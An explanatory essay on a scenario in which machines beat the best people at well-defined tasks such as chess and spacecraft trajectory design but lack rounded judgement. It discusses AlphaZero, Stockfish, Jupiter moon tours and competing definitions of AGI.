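# Machines that beat people at narrow tasks but lack rounded judgement: a scenario for the future of AI

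## What the scenario claims

In this scenario, machines outdo the best people at well-defined tasks, such as playing chess or plotting a spacecraft's course, but are worse than a competent adult at decisions that mix politics, economics and culture. The machines are not generally intelligent, and the people who live with them still feel in charge.

That makes four claims:

1. Machines beat the best people at well-defined tasks.
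2. Machines remain below a competent person in rounded judgement, which means deciding well when many kinds of consideration bear on a case, people dispute their weights and no agreed score exists.
3. Machines are therefore not artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks.
4. People feel in control: they believe that they are making the decisions that matter.

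The first claim compares machines with the best people alive, while the second compares them with someone merely competent. A machine that handled a town's budget as well as an ordinary treasurer would therefore count against the second claim, even if it did worse than a great finance minister.

### Robots, language models and agents

The scenario uses "robot" more broadly than everyday speech does, to mean any machine that acts on its own decisions, whether it has a body or is only software. A bank's program that freezes a customer's card because a payment looks odd is one example. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, defines AI about as broadly, including both "programs or devices" that perform cognitive tasks once associated with people. A washing machine running a fixed cycle is automatic but decides nothing, so it isn't a robot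 in the scenario's sense. People often blur this line, and The Aerospace Corporation (2025), an American non-profit that advises on space programmes, complains that automated and autonomous spacecraft pass for "AI-driven" ones.

Two kinds of software robot matter most at present. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text, and often images, and can attempt many kinds of task. For example, a chatbot that runs on one can draft a letter to a landlord and then explain fractions to a child. An agent uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little supervision. If someone asks it to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, it compares the flights, fills in the forms and pays.

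### A probe to Jupiter

Suppose a space agency is considering sending a probe to Jupiter. Software can find a route because engineers can specify what makes one good. They write an objective function, a rule that scores every possible solution so that a machine can search for the best one. A car's navigation system has a simple one, the number of minutes to the destination. For the probe, it might be the kilograms of propellant burnt, with a large penalty for arriving after a certain date. The software can then score far more routes than any team could by hand, keeping and varying the better ones, without anyone having to debate which of two routes is better.

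Deciding whether the mission should fly, who pays for it and what it is for is a different kind of problem, because the competing considerations have no common unit. Astronomers may prefer a telescope, a partner country may offer money only if its own instrument goes aboard, and the treasury may question spending the money at all. An official could devise a formula that gives points for discoveries and jobs, but people would then disagree about how many points each deserves. Families face the same difficulty when they decide whether a grandmother should go into a care home and have to weigh her wishes, the cost and a daughter's career.

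A reader commenting on *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier on Security, 2025) wrote that AI is effective where a question has a single correct answer and ineffective where it has none or many. Another reader doubted that questions of fact and questions of judgement can be separated so neatly. Figures may one day show that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, he wrote, but society would still have to make a judgement about the deaths they do cause.

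The Jupiter mission has the same problem. If the probe carries plutonium and the route that uses the least propellant swings back past the Earth to gather speed, the choice of route also depends on whether the public consents to the risk. The software will still return the route that uses the least propellant. Somebody has to notice that the objective function leaves out public consent, which is also part of judgement.

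### How the claims come apart

The first two claims are empirical. The first is fairly easy to test by holding the contest and checking the score. The second is harder to test because the decisions it concerns have no score, which makes it hard both to decide well and to show who decided badly. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether predictions came true, whether a business made money, or what experienced people thought of the decision afterwards.

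The scenario claims that machines beat people at narrow tasks and that they lack rounded judgement. Either claim can be true without the other. When human champions still beat the best chess programs, computers had no political sense either, so the second claim was true but the first was false for chess. If a machine mastered both chess and budgets, the first claim would be true and the second false.

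The third claim, that such a machine is therefore not AGI, depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must match people across the *whole* range of cognitive tasks, and judgement is one of those tasks, then a machine without judgement is not AGI. But *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) requires only that a machine do "a broad range of cognitive tasks" about as well as people do, or better. A machine could meet that definition and still fail the stricter one because it was a poor judge of whether to fly to Jupiter. Good judgement would not be enough to make a machine AGI either, since one with excellent political sense might fail the strict definition because it could not learn an unfamiliar job.

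The science writer Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that a machine's breadth of ability and its level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He notes that, by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago.

The fourth claim depends much more on psychology and institutions than on how intelligent the machines are. A traveller can feel helpless in front of a ticket barrier that has no intelligence at all. Conversely, the board of the space agency could vote on the Jupiter mission after reading a summary, a ranking of options and a recommendation, all produced by an AI system, and still feel that it had made the decision. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk that the policy researcher Helen Toner gave in October 2025, describes a possible world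 roughly like this, in which people keep many positions of power and increasingly take advice from AI. If the advice is better than what the board could have managed alone, the second claim is false, but the fourth may still be true.

### Published versions

Writing on interstellar travel is a good source for the scenario, because a signal from anyone who could help a probe at another star would take years to reach it. The probe's designers therefore have to say in advance which decisions a machine could make by itself.

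Hein and Baxter sort such probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science programme that people fixed beforehand. A Philosopher devises its own. A Founder builds habitats for settlers, and an Ambassador makes contact with aliens. The Explorer could run on existing techniques, in their view: image recognition plus a search program whose objective functions stay fixed throughout the mission. They express its weakness with a measure of general intelligence taken from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel:

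Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time spans T. V is the reward that the agent π can expect in each case, and ν and γ are the weights given to each environment and each goal. Hein and Baxter assume, and the algebra does not prove, that an Explorer earns almost no reward in surroundings unlike those in its training data, so its total falls towards zero the more the new star system differs from the solar system.

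The measure also raises a concern for anyone interested in uneven abilities, because one total can hide the difference between breadth and narrow brilliance on which the scenario depends. In the paper's example, an agent with an expected reward of 0.2 on each of two goals scores the same as an agent with 0.4 on a single goal.

Hein and Baxter argue that most interstellar missions do not need AGI, since narrow but high-performance AI could in principle do the specific tasks. Political questions arise with the Ambassador, a type of probe that would deal with an alien culture, which they say "might require a sophisticated political and ethical understanding". Ronald Bracewell, who proposed probes of this type in 1960, thought that one might have to avoid stirring up rivalries among the groups it contacted. Hein and Baxter suggest that people debate and agree a policy before launch to guide the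 machine, which would leave at least some of the political judgement to people on Earth.

Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, draws a similar line. In *Hybrid AI for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery (2023) finds it plausible that AI is good enough for a flyby, but unclear whether it could search for life, which requires forming and testing hypotheses in unknown surroundings. He rules out current AI for meetings with living aliens because it does not reproduce the way people reason about values. His example is that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, which is much narrower than rounded judgement. According to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, a later paper of his describes today's AI as a collection of approaches with "narrow specialist capabilities". The same article reports that the paper is mainly about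 other kinds of neural network and leaves language models aside, so it is weak evidence about the systems most people now mean by AI.

These writers come close to the first three claims. They offer little on the fourth, because nobody on Earth could steer a probe whose signals take years to arrive. Radio signals from Jupiter take less than an hour, so who should control a probe there is an open question. The Planetary Report, the magazine of a society of space enthusiasts, holds that much remains to be worked out before AI commands missions in deep space, partly because AI's methods can be hard to trust.

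A book reviewed in The Space Review makes a blunter version of the first two claims. Its authors listed thirteen categories in which people had the advantage over robots in 2012, and predicted that twenty to thirty years later people would keep it in only a couple, "cognition and decision-making". The reviewer fairly objected that they gave no argument for this.

The most similar modern view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In lecture slides in the newsletter, Narayanan says human ability is limited in chess by a shortage of computation, in medical research by a shortage of knowledge, and in writing by something intrinsic to the task. Faster machines help most where computation is the limit, and "most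 tasks aren't like chess".

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast still differs from the scenario's. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at foreseeing events such as elections. A machine that matched trained people would fit that prediction but refute the scenario's claim that machines stay *below* a competent person. They also go further than the scenario on control, arguing that people can keep actual control of AI without great difficulty, whereas the scenario says only that people feel in control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes this and five of their other theses.

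Even supporters of the forecast may accept one half of it without the other. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan described a future in an interview in which chief executives hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. The poster, who finds this puzzling, is paraphrasing him. If the paraphrase is accurate, people would keep the top jobs in that future, but machines would supply much of the judgement.

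### Snapshot, plateau or permanent limit

"Machines lack judgement" can describe a single moment, a period of several decades, or all time to come. Each reading needs different evidence, and people arguing about the scenario often switch between them.

A snapshot describes AI only at a given date. The Irish Times' *Mission to Mars* says that computers can learn to beat people at chess or the quiz show Jeopardy, that crossing the road is another matter, and that a machine that outsmarts people in general will probably come one day. Snapshots usually become outdated, and driverless taxis have since made the road look like a poor example. In late 2026 AI is far better than people at some tasks, with mathematics and programming among its strongest subjects, and far worse at others. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) describes this pattern. OpenAI says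 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the Astra model it released in September, while other researchers told Musser that today's systems still fall short.

A plateau is a bolder forecast, because the weakness would have to survive years of further progress. The book in The Space Review implies that the plateau will last until sometime between 2032 and 2042. Hein and Baxter put the typical estimate for AGI around the middle of the century, so they also expect the plateau to end. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable spans decades, and they decline to say what comes afterwards. But they expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities keep growing fast, and slow adoption is not evidence that a machine lacks judgement.

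Toner writes about jaggedness, the tendency of AI systems to excel at one task and fail at another that people find no harder. She thinks it may well continue, partly because a machine can practise endlessly on work that is easy to check, such as computer code, but much less on something like business strategy. She adds that AI could still overtake people at most or all things in the long run. Her argument therefore supports a period of jaggedness of unknown length.

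The version of the scenario in which machines always lack rounded judgement is the hardest to defend, because one machine with sound political judgement would refute it and no number of failures could prove it. Even sympathetic accounts of it are tentative. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick allows that there might be extremely capable AI systems "which never quite fully overlap with human tasks". The main obstacle he names is that language models do not remember new tasks and learn from them permanently. AI companies are already working on this, and he says only that it may be harder to solve than researchers expect.

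## How machines surpassed people at board games and trajectory design

Machines have beaten the best people for longest at chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and programs have pulled further ahead since. The comparison is less clear in trajectory design because the human experts also use software, so its contests are between teams that automate more of the work and teams that automate less.

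### Search with a hand-written evaluation

Deep Blue, like most strong chess programs of the next twenty years, combined a search with an evaluation. The search tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and so builds a branching tree of possible games. No computer can follow the whole tree to the end of the game, so the program stops some way down and scores the positions it has reached. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a free program that won a leading computer championship that year, used a weighted sum, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write as:

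v(s, w) = φ(s) · w

Here φ(s) lists features of the position s, such as the pieces each side has, the safety of the kings and the pawn structure, and w lists the weight of each feature. Grandmasters supplied the features, and programmers tuned the weights partly by hand.

The program then works back up the tree, assuming that each player picks the best move for them. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. If a bishop move allows a reply that wins the queen, and the program has already found a safer move, it can drop the bishop move without checking the thirty other replies. With this and many other shortcuts, Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second.

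The drawback was that people had to supply the knowledge anew for each game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found rules of thumb for Go that worked well enough to write into a program.

### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed the hand-written knowledge. Its program AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network whose settings are random, and it improves by playing against itself. The network takes a position s and produces two things:

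(p, v) = f_θ(s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable settings. The list p gives a probability for each possible move, as a first guess at what to play. The number v forecasts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before training, both outputs are random.

Before each move the program runs a tree search, with 800 simulated lines of play during training. Each simulation begins at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position it takes the move a for which this sum is largest:

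Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. DeepMind had already used this rule in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go.

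Suppose the search has tried move A 90 times and move B 10 times, with averages of 0.3 and 0.1. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and c is 1. A then scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 10/91, or about 0.37, while B scores 0.1 + 0.4 × 10/11, or about 0.46. The search therefore tries B next, although A has done better so far, because it has tried B much less often. If B's average stays at 0.1, the search goes back to A after trying B five times.

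When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities, π, and uses them to draw its actual move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.

The program then retrains the network on the games it has played, adjusting θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

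l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network forecast the wrong result. The second shrinks as the network's first guesses come closer to the moves the search preferred, and the third penalizes extreme settings (its c is a different constant from the one in the search). Looking ahead usually finds better moves than a first guess, so the network's guesses improve as it learns to copy the search. Better guesses then make the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

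Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero at chess for nine hours, during which it played 44 million games against itself. They used 5,000 specialised Google chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish in a match of 100 games at a minute a move, winning 28 and drawing the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second.

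The same method, with almost the same settings, also beat Elmo, the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. In Go, it took eight hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, but "general" refers to the method, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

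Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, now combines the older kind of search with knowledge that ultimately comes from the newer kind of program. In 2020, with version 12, its developers replaced most of the hand-written evaluation with a small neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that this network is quick enough to score every position that the alpha-beta search reaches. The developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. They trained the network for the newest version, Stockfish 19, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's ideas.

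### How large the gap is

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, gives Stockfish a rating of 3700 and puts the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. Under the Elo formula, this 818-point difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−818/400)), or about 0.99 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about one point in 100 games, most likely from two draws.

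That figure is less exact than it looks, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earns its rating against other programs, so the two are not directly comparable. Stockfish's rating also varies between lists. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on the time allowed. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the same version 4093 and 3829 on lists for two variants of chess that rearrange the starting position.

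Handicap games are better evidence because a person plays the machine directly. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in 2025 a version of Leela tuned to start without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2 in online blitz. Blitz is fast chess, which suits computers, but an extra knight is an enormous advantage between grandmasters.

Chess programs have also surpassed their own earlier versions. *PAWN* (2026) rates the original Stockfish 945 points below Stockfish 18, so the original would be expected to win none of a hundred games against it.

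### Fortresses

An ordinary club player can still evaluate some positions better than Stockfish. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces cannot win but can stop the other side from breaking through. White might have an extra rook while locked pawns close off the whole board and Black's king shuffles between two squares behind them. A person can quickly see that neither side will make progress, but Stockfish scores White as ahead because of the rook, and its search doesn't lower the score because no line of play goes badly for White.

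Such a game usually ends under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, mainly an argument about AI and control of the future, reports that Stockfish's score stays high until its search looks far enough ahead to reach that draw.

The error can last a long time. In one computer tournament, Leela built a fortress from a lost position, and Stockfish scored it as +7 after examining 11 billion positions. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the score then stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than a hundred moves. The paper's own network, trained for Leela, put the chance of a draw at 76% and strongly favoured the only move that held the draw.

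Artificial positions make the cause clearer. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes variations on a locked position devised by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has far more material but can make no progress. Stockfish scored the original position as bad for White. When the experimenters added enough white pieces to give White more material than Black, Stockfish scored the new position as winning for White, though both positions are draws.

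The forum post adds that Leela does no better on the positions it discusses, but Leela does better on some other fortresses. McShane describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew after 132 moves, though Stockfish had evaluated the position as all but won. Stockfish still won the match. All these games came before Stockfish 18 and 19, so the newest versions may handle fortresses better.

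A commenter under the post gives a likely reason why the weakness lasted so long. Developers accept a change to Stockfish only if it holds up in thousands of games that the program plays against itself, and fortresses are too rare for the extra code to improve its overall results. He thinks somebody could easily make a version that recognised fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. The developers want the program to win games, and misjudging a few draws barely affects that.

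### Gravity assists

A spacecraft can change course using almost no fuel by flying close to one of Jupiter's moons, a manoeuvre called a gravity assist. Measured from the moon, the spacecraft leaves as fast as it arrived and only its direction has changed. But because the moon is moving round Jupiter, the flyby also changes the spacecraft's speed relative to Jupiter. The spacecraft speeds up if the flyby turns it towards the moon's direction of travel, and slows down if it turns the other way. The moon's orbit changes too, but by far too little to notice.

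The size of the turn, d, follows from three quantities:

sin(d/2) = 1 / (1 + r v²/μ)

r is the distance from the moon's centre at the closest point, v is the spacecraft's speed relative to the moon before the moon's gravity has much effect, and μ measures the strength of that gravity. Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, has a radius of about 2,634 km and a μ of about 9,888 km³/s². For a flyby at 6 km/s and a height of 100 km, r is 2,734 km and r v²/μ is about 9.95. So sin(d/2) is 1/10.95, or 0.091, and the spacecraft turns by about 10 degrees.

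Turning ten degrees at that speed changes the velocity by roughly 1.1 km/s. The contest described below specifies a 2,000-kilogram craft with an electric engine that produces 0.1 newtons of thrust. That engine would have to run continuously for about eight months to make the same change.

Even so, the turn is small. Flying lower hardly helps, since a pass at 50 km still turns the spacecraft by less than 11 degrees. Arriving at half the speed turns it by about 33 degrees, but slowing down first takes more flybys. A tour that passes over many different parts of several moons therefore needs a great many flybys.

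Each flyby also adds choices, because the spacecraft can pass over different parts of the moon and then head for any moon, including the same one. In the Jupiter problem from *Search for a Grand Tour of the Jupiter Galilean Moons* (Izzo, Simões and colleagues, 2013), the spacecraft had an average of 60 options at each flyby. Five flybys give 60⁵ possible sequences, about 780 million, and ten give about 6 × 10¹⁷, while the team's best tour had 141 flybys.

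### The contest to tour Jupiter's moons

The European Space Agency (ESA) started the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition in 2005. The competition gives teams of engineers and mathematicians about four weeks to work on a nearly impossible problem, and by tradition the winners set the next one. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set the sixth problem in September 2012, and 33 teams registered.

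The task was to survey Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto within four years. The organisers divided each moon into 32 faces, like the panels of a football. A spacecraft earned a face's points by making its closest approach above it, and could earn them only once. Each face was worth one to three points depending on its scientific interest, and faces on Europa counted double. Covering every face would earn 324 points.

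A joint team from Turin Polytechnic and Sapienza University of Rome won with 311. *Tour of Jupiter Galilean moons* (Colasurdo, Zavoli and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team first worked out a strategy and then looked for a trajectory to fit it. They planned six series of flybys, timing the spacecraft's orbit to match one moon at a time so that it met that moon repeatedly. To find good dates, they treated the moons' orbits as flat circles and ignored the engine. They then computed the real path with an "indirect" optimisation program, which solves the mathematical conditions an optimal path must satisfy. In a later award entry, Izzo and colleagues called the winning solution "manual", which is fair only for the strategy.

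Izzo's team, based at ESA, left much more to the computer. An early version of their algorithm came second in the contest, and they went on improving it after the contest had ended. It works in three stages:

1. The program looks for a way into orbit around Jupiter. It represents a route by 16 numbers, such as the launch date and the height of each flyby, and improves populations of such routes by a method called differential evolution. This makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two routes to a third, mixes in parts of an existing route, and keeps whichever of the old and new ones scores better.
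2. From there it adds one flyby at a time. For each face within reach and each possible next moon, the same method searches for the transfer that needs the least push from the engine. That takes about a tenth of a second.
3. Since it can't follow every branch, it compares partial tours that have used up about the same amount of *time*, extends the best 50 and discards the rest.

The third stage made a large difference. When the team instead compared tours with the same number of flybys, they could not reach 300 points.

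In the final experiment they ran 360 searches on 32 processors for just under eight days, solving about half a billion small optimisation problems. Thirty-four searches beat 311 points, and the best reached 316, a score that JPL's organisers verified. That tour covered 120 of the 128 faces, against the winners' 115. It also switched often between moons, whereas most other strong entries finished with one moon before going on to the next. According to the award entry, many specialists at a conference in November 2012 had thought 311 unbeatable or nearly so.

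That was a real victory over the best human design, but the comparison was uneven. The Italians had a month, while Izzo's team beat their score only after the contest, with extra time and a known score to beat. People also made many of the decisions for the algorithm. Izzo and colleagues chose how to turn a route into numbers, tested three optimisation methods, limited flight times to force a quick capture, and decided how to rank unfinished tours. Izzo told ESA that somebody has to break a problem down into a form evolution can work with, after which it can run without active human involvement.

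The score of 316 did not stand for long either. According to ESA, Yang Gao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a score of 320 in August 2014. ESA's account of the competition does not describe the method used or mention any outside check of the score.

### Language models as trajectory designers

Teams of people still win these contests, with ever more powerful software. In the thirteenth edition, in 2025, teams had to plan a tour of an invented planetary system for a spacecraft with a solar sail, which is pushed by starlight. ESA lists Tsinghua University as the winner. The third-placed team's tour made 133 scoring flybys. *Exoplanetary Tour Design with Solar Sails* (2026) describes the team's method, which used beam search to keep only the most promising partial tours at each step and then adjusted large stretches of the route all at once. As at Jupiter, people devised the search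 and the computer carried it out.

More recent work tests whether AI can devise the search as well. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) gave the problem from the twelfth competition to agents running on language models. The agents had to plan a fleet of mining ships that would visit some of 60,000 asteroids and bring back as much material as possible, but none of their attempts scored a point.

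The failures were mostly elementary. The agents mixed up kilometres with metres and days with seconds. Some kept adding a blank line to the end of the solution file, which crashed the official checking program. When a calculation failed because of a unit error, agents often widened the range of launch dates and tried again without checking their inputs.

Their plans were much better than their programs. Experts who had competed themselves wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria for judging the plans, and the average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a language model did the marking, and the marks depended heavily on which model was used. For the same ten plans by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 19.75 and GPT-5 gave 10.75. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The zero result is out of date as a guide to current systems, because the newest models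 in the study come from late 2025 and AI has become far better at programming since then.

Two later projects had more success by giving the AI a narrower job. In *EvoDuet* (2026), a system that alternates between searching the web and rewriting a program worked on a route to the comet 67P by way of Earth and Mars. Its score was stuck at 0.401 until it found a description of a standard way to evaluate such routes and rewrote several hundred lines of its program, including the part that sets the direction of departure. The score then rose to 0.808.

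*PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) lets an engineer describe in ordinary language how one spacecraft should approach another. AI coding tools help turn the description into a mathematical problem, and a conventional optimiser calculates the path. The system produced a trajectory for all 50 test requests, and 47 did what the engineer intended. Neither project compared its results with those of the best human designers, so they are evidence that AI can take over some of the setup, but not that it does it better than people.

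### What the two fields have in common

Chess and trajectory design both have fixed rules. A bishop moves the same way in every game, and Jupiter's gravity stays the same whatever route a spacecraft takes. A method that worked in the last million trials will therefore work in the next one.

Board games and trajectory design also both have an exact simulator. AlphaZero can compute the position that follows any move, and the equations of motion give a spacecraft's path to within very small errors. This accuracy matters because a search can produce invalid solutions when the simulation leaves out a rule. During their search, Izzo and colleagues did not check a penalty for the shielding needed near Jupiter, and roughly one in ten of the resulting tours broke the competition's rules.

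These tasks also have an agreed score. Nobody disputes a checkmate, and all 33 teams accepted the points for each face. Finally, each trial takes little effort and failure harms no one, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. Together these conditions make a task *verifiable*, meaning people can check a result quickly, with little effort and without dispute. They also let a machine improve without a person marking its work.

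Decisions that call for rounded judgement rarely meet any of the four conditions. Even the Jupiter contest depended on such a decision, because JPL's organisers had to decide how much more Europa's faces were worth before any computer could start.

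## Why specialised superiority is not general intelligence

AI researchers agree that a chess engine is not generally intelligent, but they disagree about which machine would be. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim about his company's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

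*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) identifies two points on which definitions of general intelligence differ. The first is whether a machine must already be able to do the required tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: all tasks, all tasks people can do, or only important ones. A chess engine meets none of the main definitions, though the reason varies from one to another.

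### Success across many environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If somebody changed the rules of chess, they wrote, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Their measure is:

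Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including ones as simple as a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

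Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents look for simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play would then add at most 2^−1000, a decimal that starts with about 300 zeros, to a chess engine's total score. In nearly every other environment, the engine would score only by chance.

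The same arithmetic makes the measure a poor guide to rounded judgement. A town's budget would take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so an agent could mishandle every town budget in the country and lose almost none of its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure more generally because environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The score also depends on the computer language used to measure the programs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case.

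### Efficiency at learning new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. His definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Great skill is therefore weak evidence of intelligence if it took enormous practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games to master chess, while a child can play sensibly after a few dozen. The chess engine Stockfish can't learn draughts unless programmers rebuild it.

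Language models used to do badly on tests of this kind. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both leading models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society adds that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

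That is a huge improvement within months, and it puts Astra in a different class from any chess engine. But ARC Prize warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The comparison with people measures only actions inside the games. It excludes the model's vast earlier training, which would count as experience under Chollet's definition. Each game also has a definite goal, even if it is well hidden, whereas people deciding whether to fly to Jupiter disagree about what the goal is.

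### Depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and Fiedel, 2024), from Google DeepMind, separates performance from generality in a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the two columns are for narrow and general systems. An "Emerging" system performs roughly at the level of an unskilled person, a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody.

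*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso and Stockfish and AlphaZero as narrow and Superhuman. Playing even better chess would not move any of them into the general column. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places the chatbots of 2024 in that column, but only at the Emerging level.

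To be a Competent AGI, a system must perform at the median skilled adult's level on *most* tasks. OpenAI similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A machine with poor political judgement could meet either definition, but it would have more trouble meeting that of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, which requires a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

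### A list of human abilities

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a financial threshold, under which AGI would be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They define AGI instead as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they test for it with a list of abilities that psychologists have built up over a century of testing people. Each of ten abilities is worth ten percentage points:

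| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on their table. GPT-5 is several generations behind the best current systems, so its 57% is a poor guide to how they would score.

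Stockfish would score close to zero, since it can't read the questions and the list doesn't include chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) presents this as a strength of the method. Psychologists fixed the list before anyone tested a machine, so a system can't pass by doing well only on tasks that suit it.

The list barely covers rounded judgement, though. It includes several things that good judgement needs, such as planning, knowledge of institutions and an understanding of what other people believe, but no category covers choosing between considerations when people disagree about how much each one matters. The only listed ability with "judgment" in its name concerns music, and one of the sample questions is which of two notes is higher. A machine could therefore score 100% and still be a poor choice to run a town's finances.

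### Collections of specialist programs

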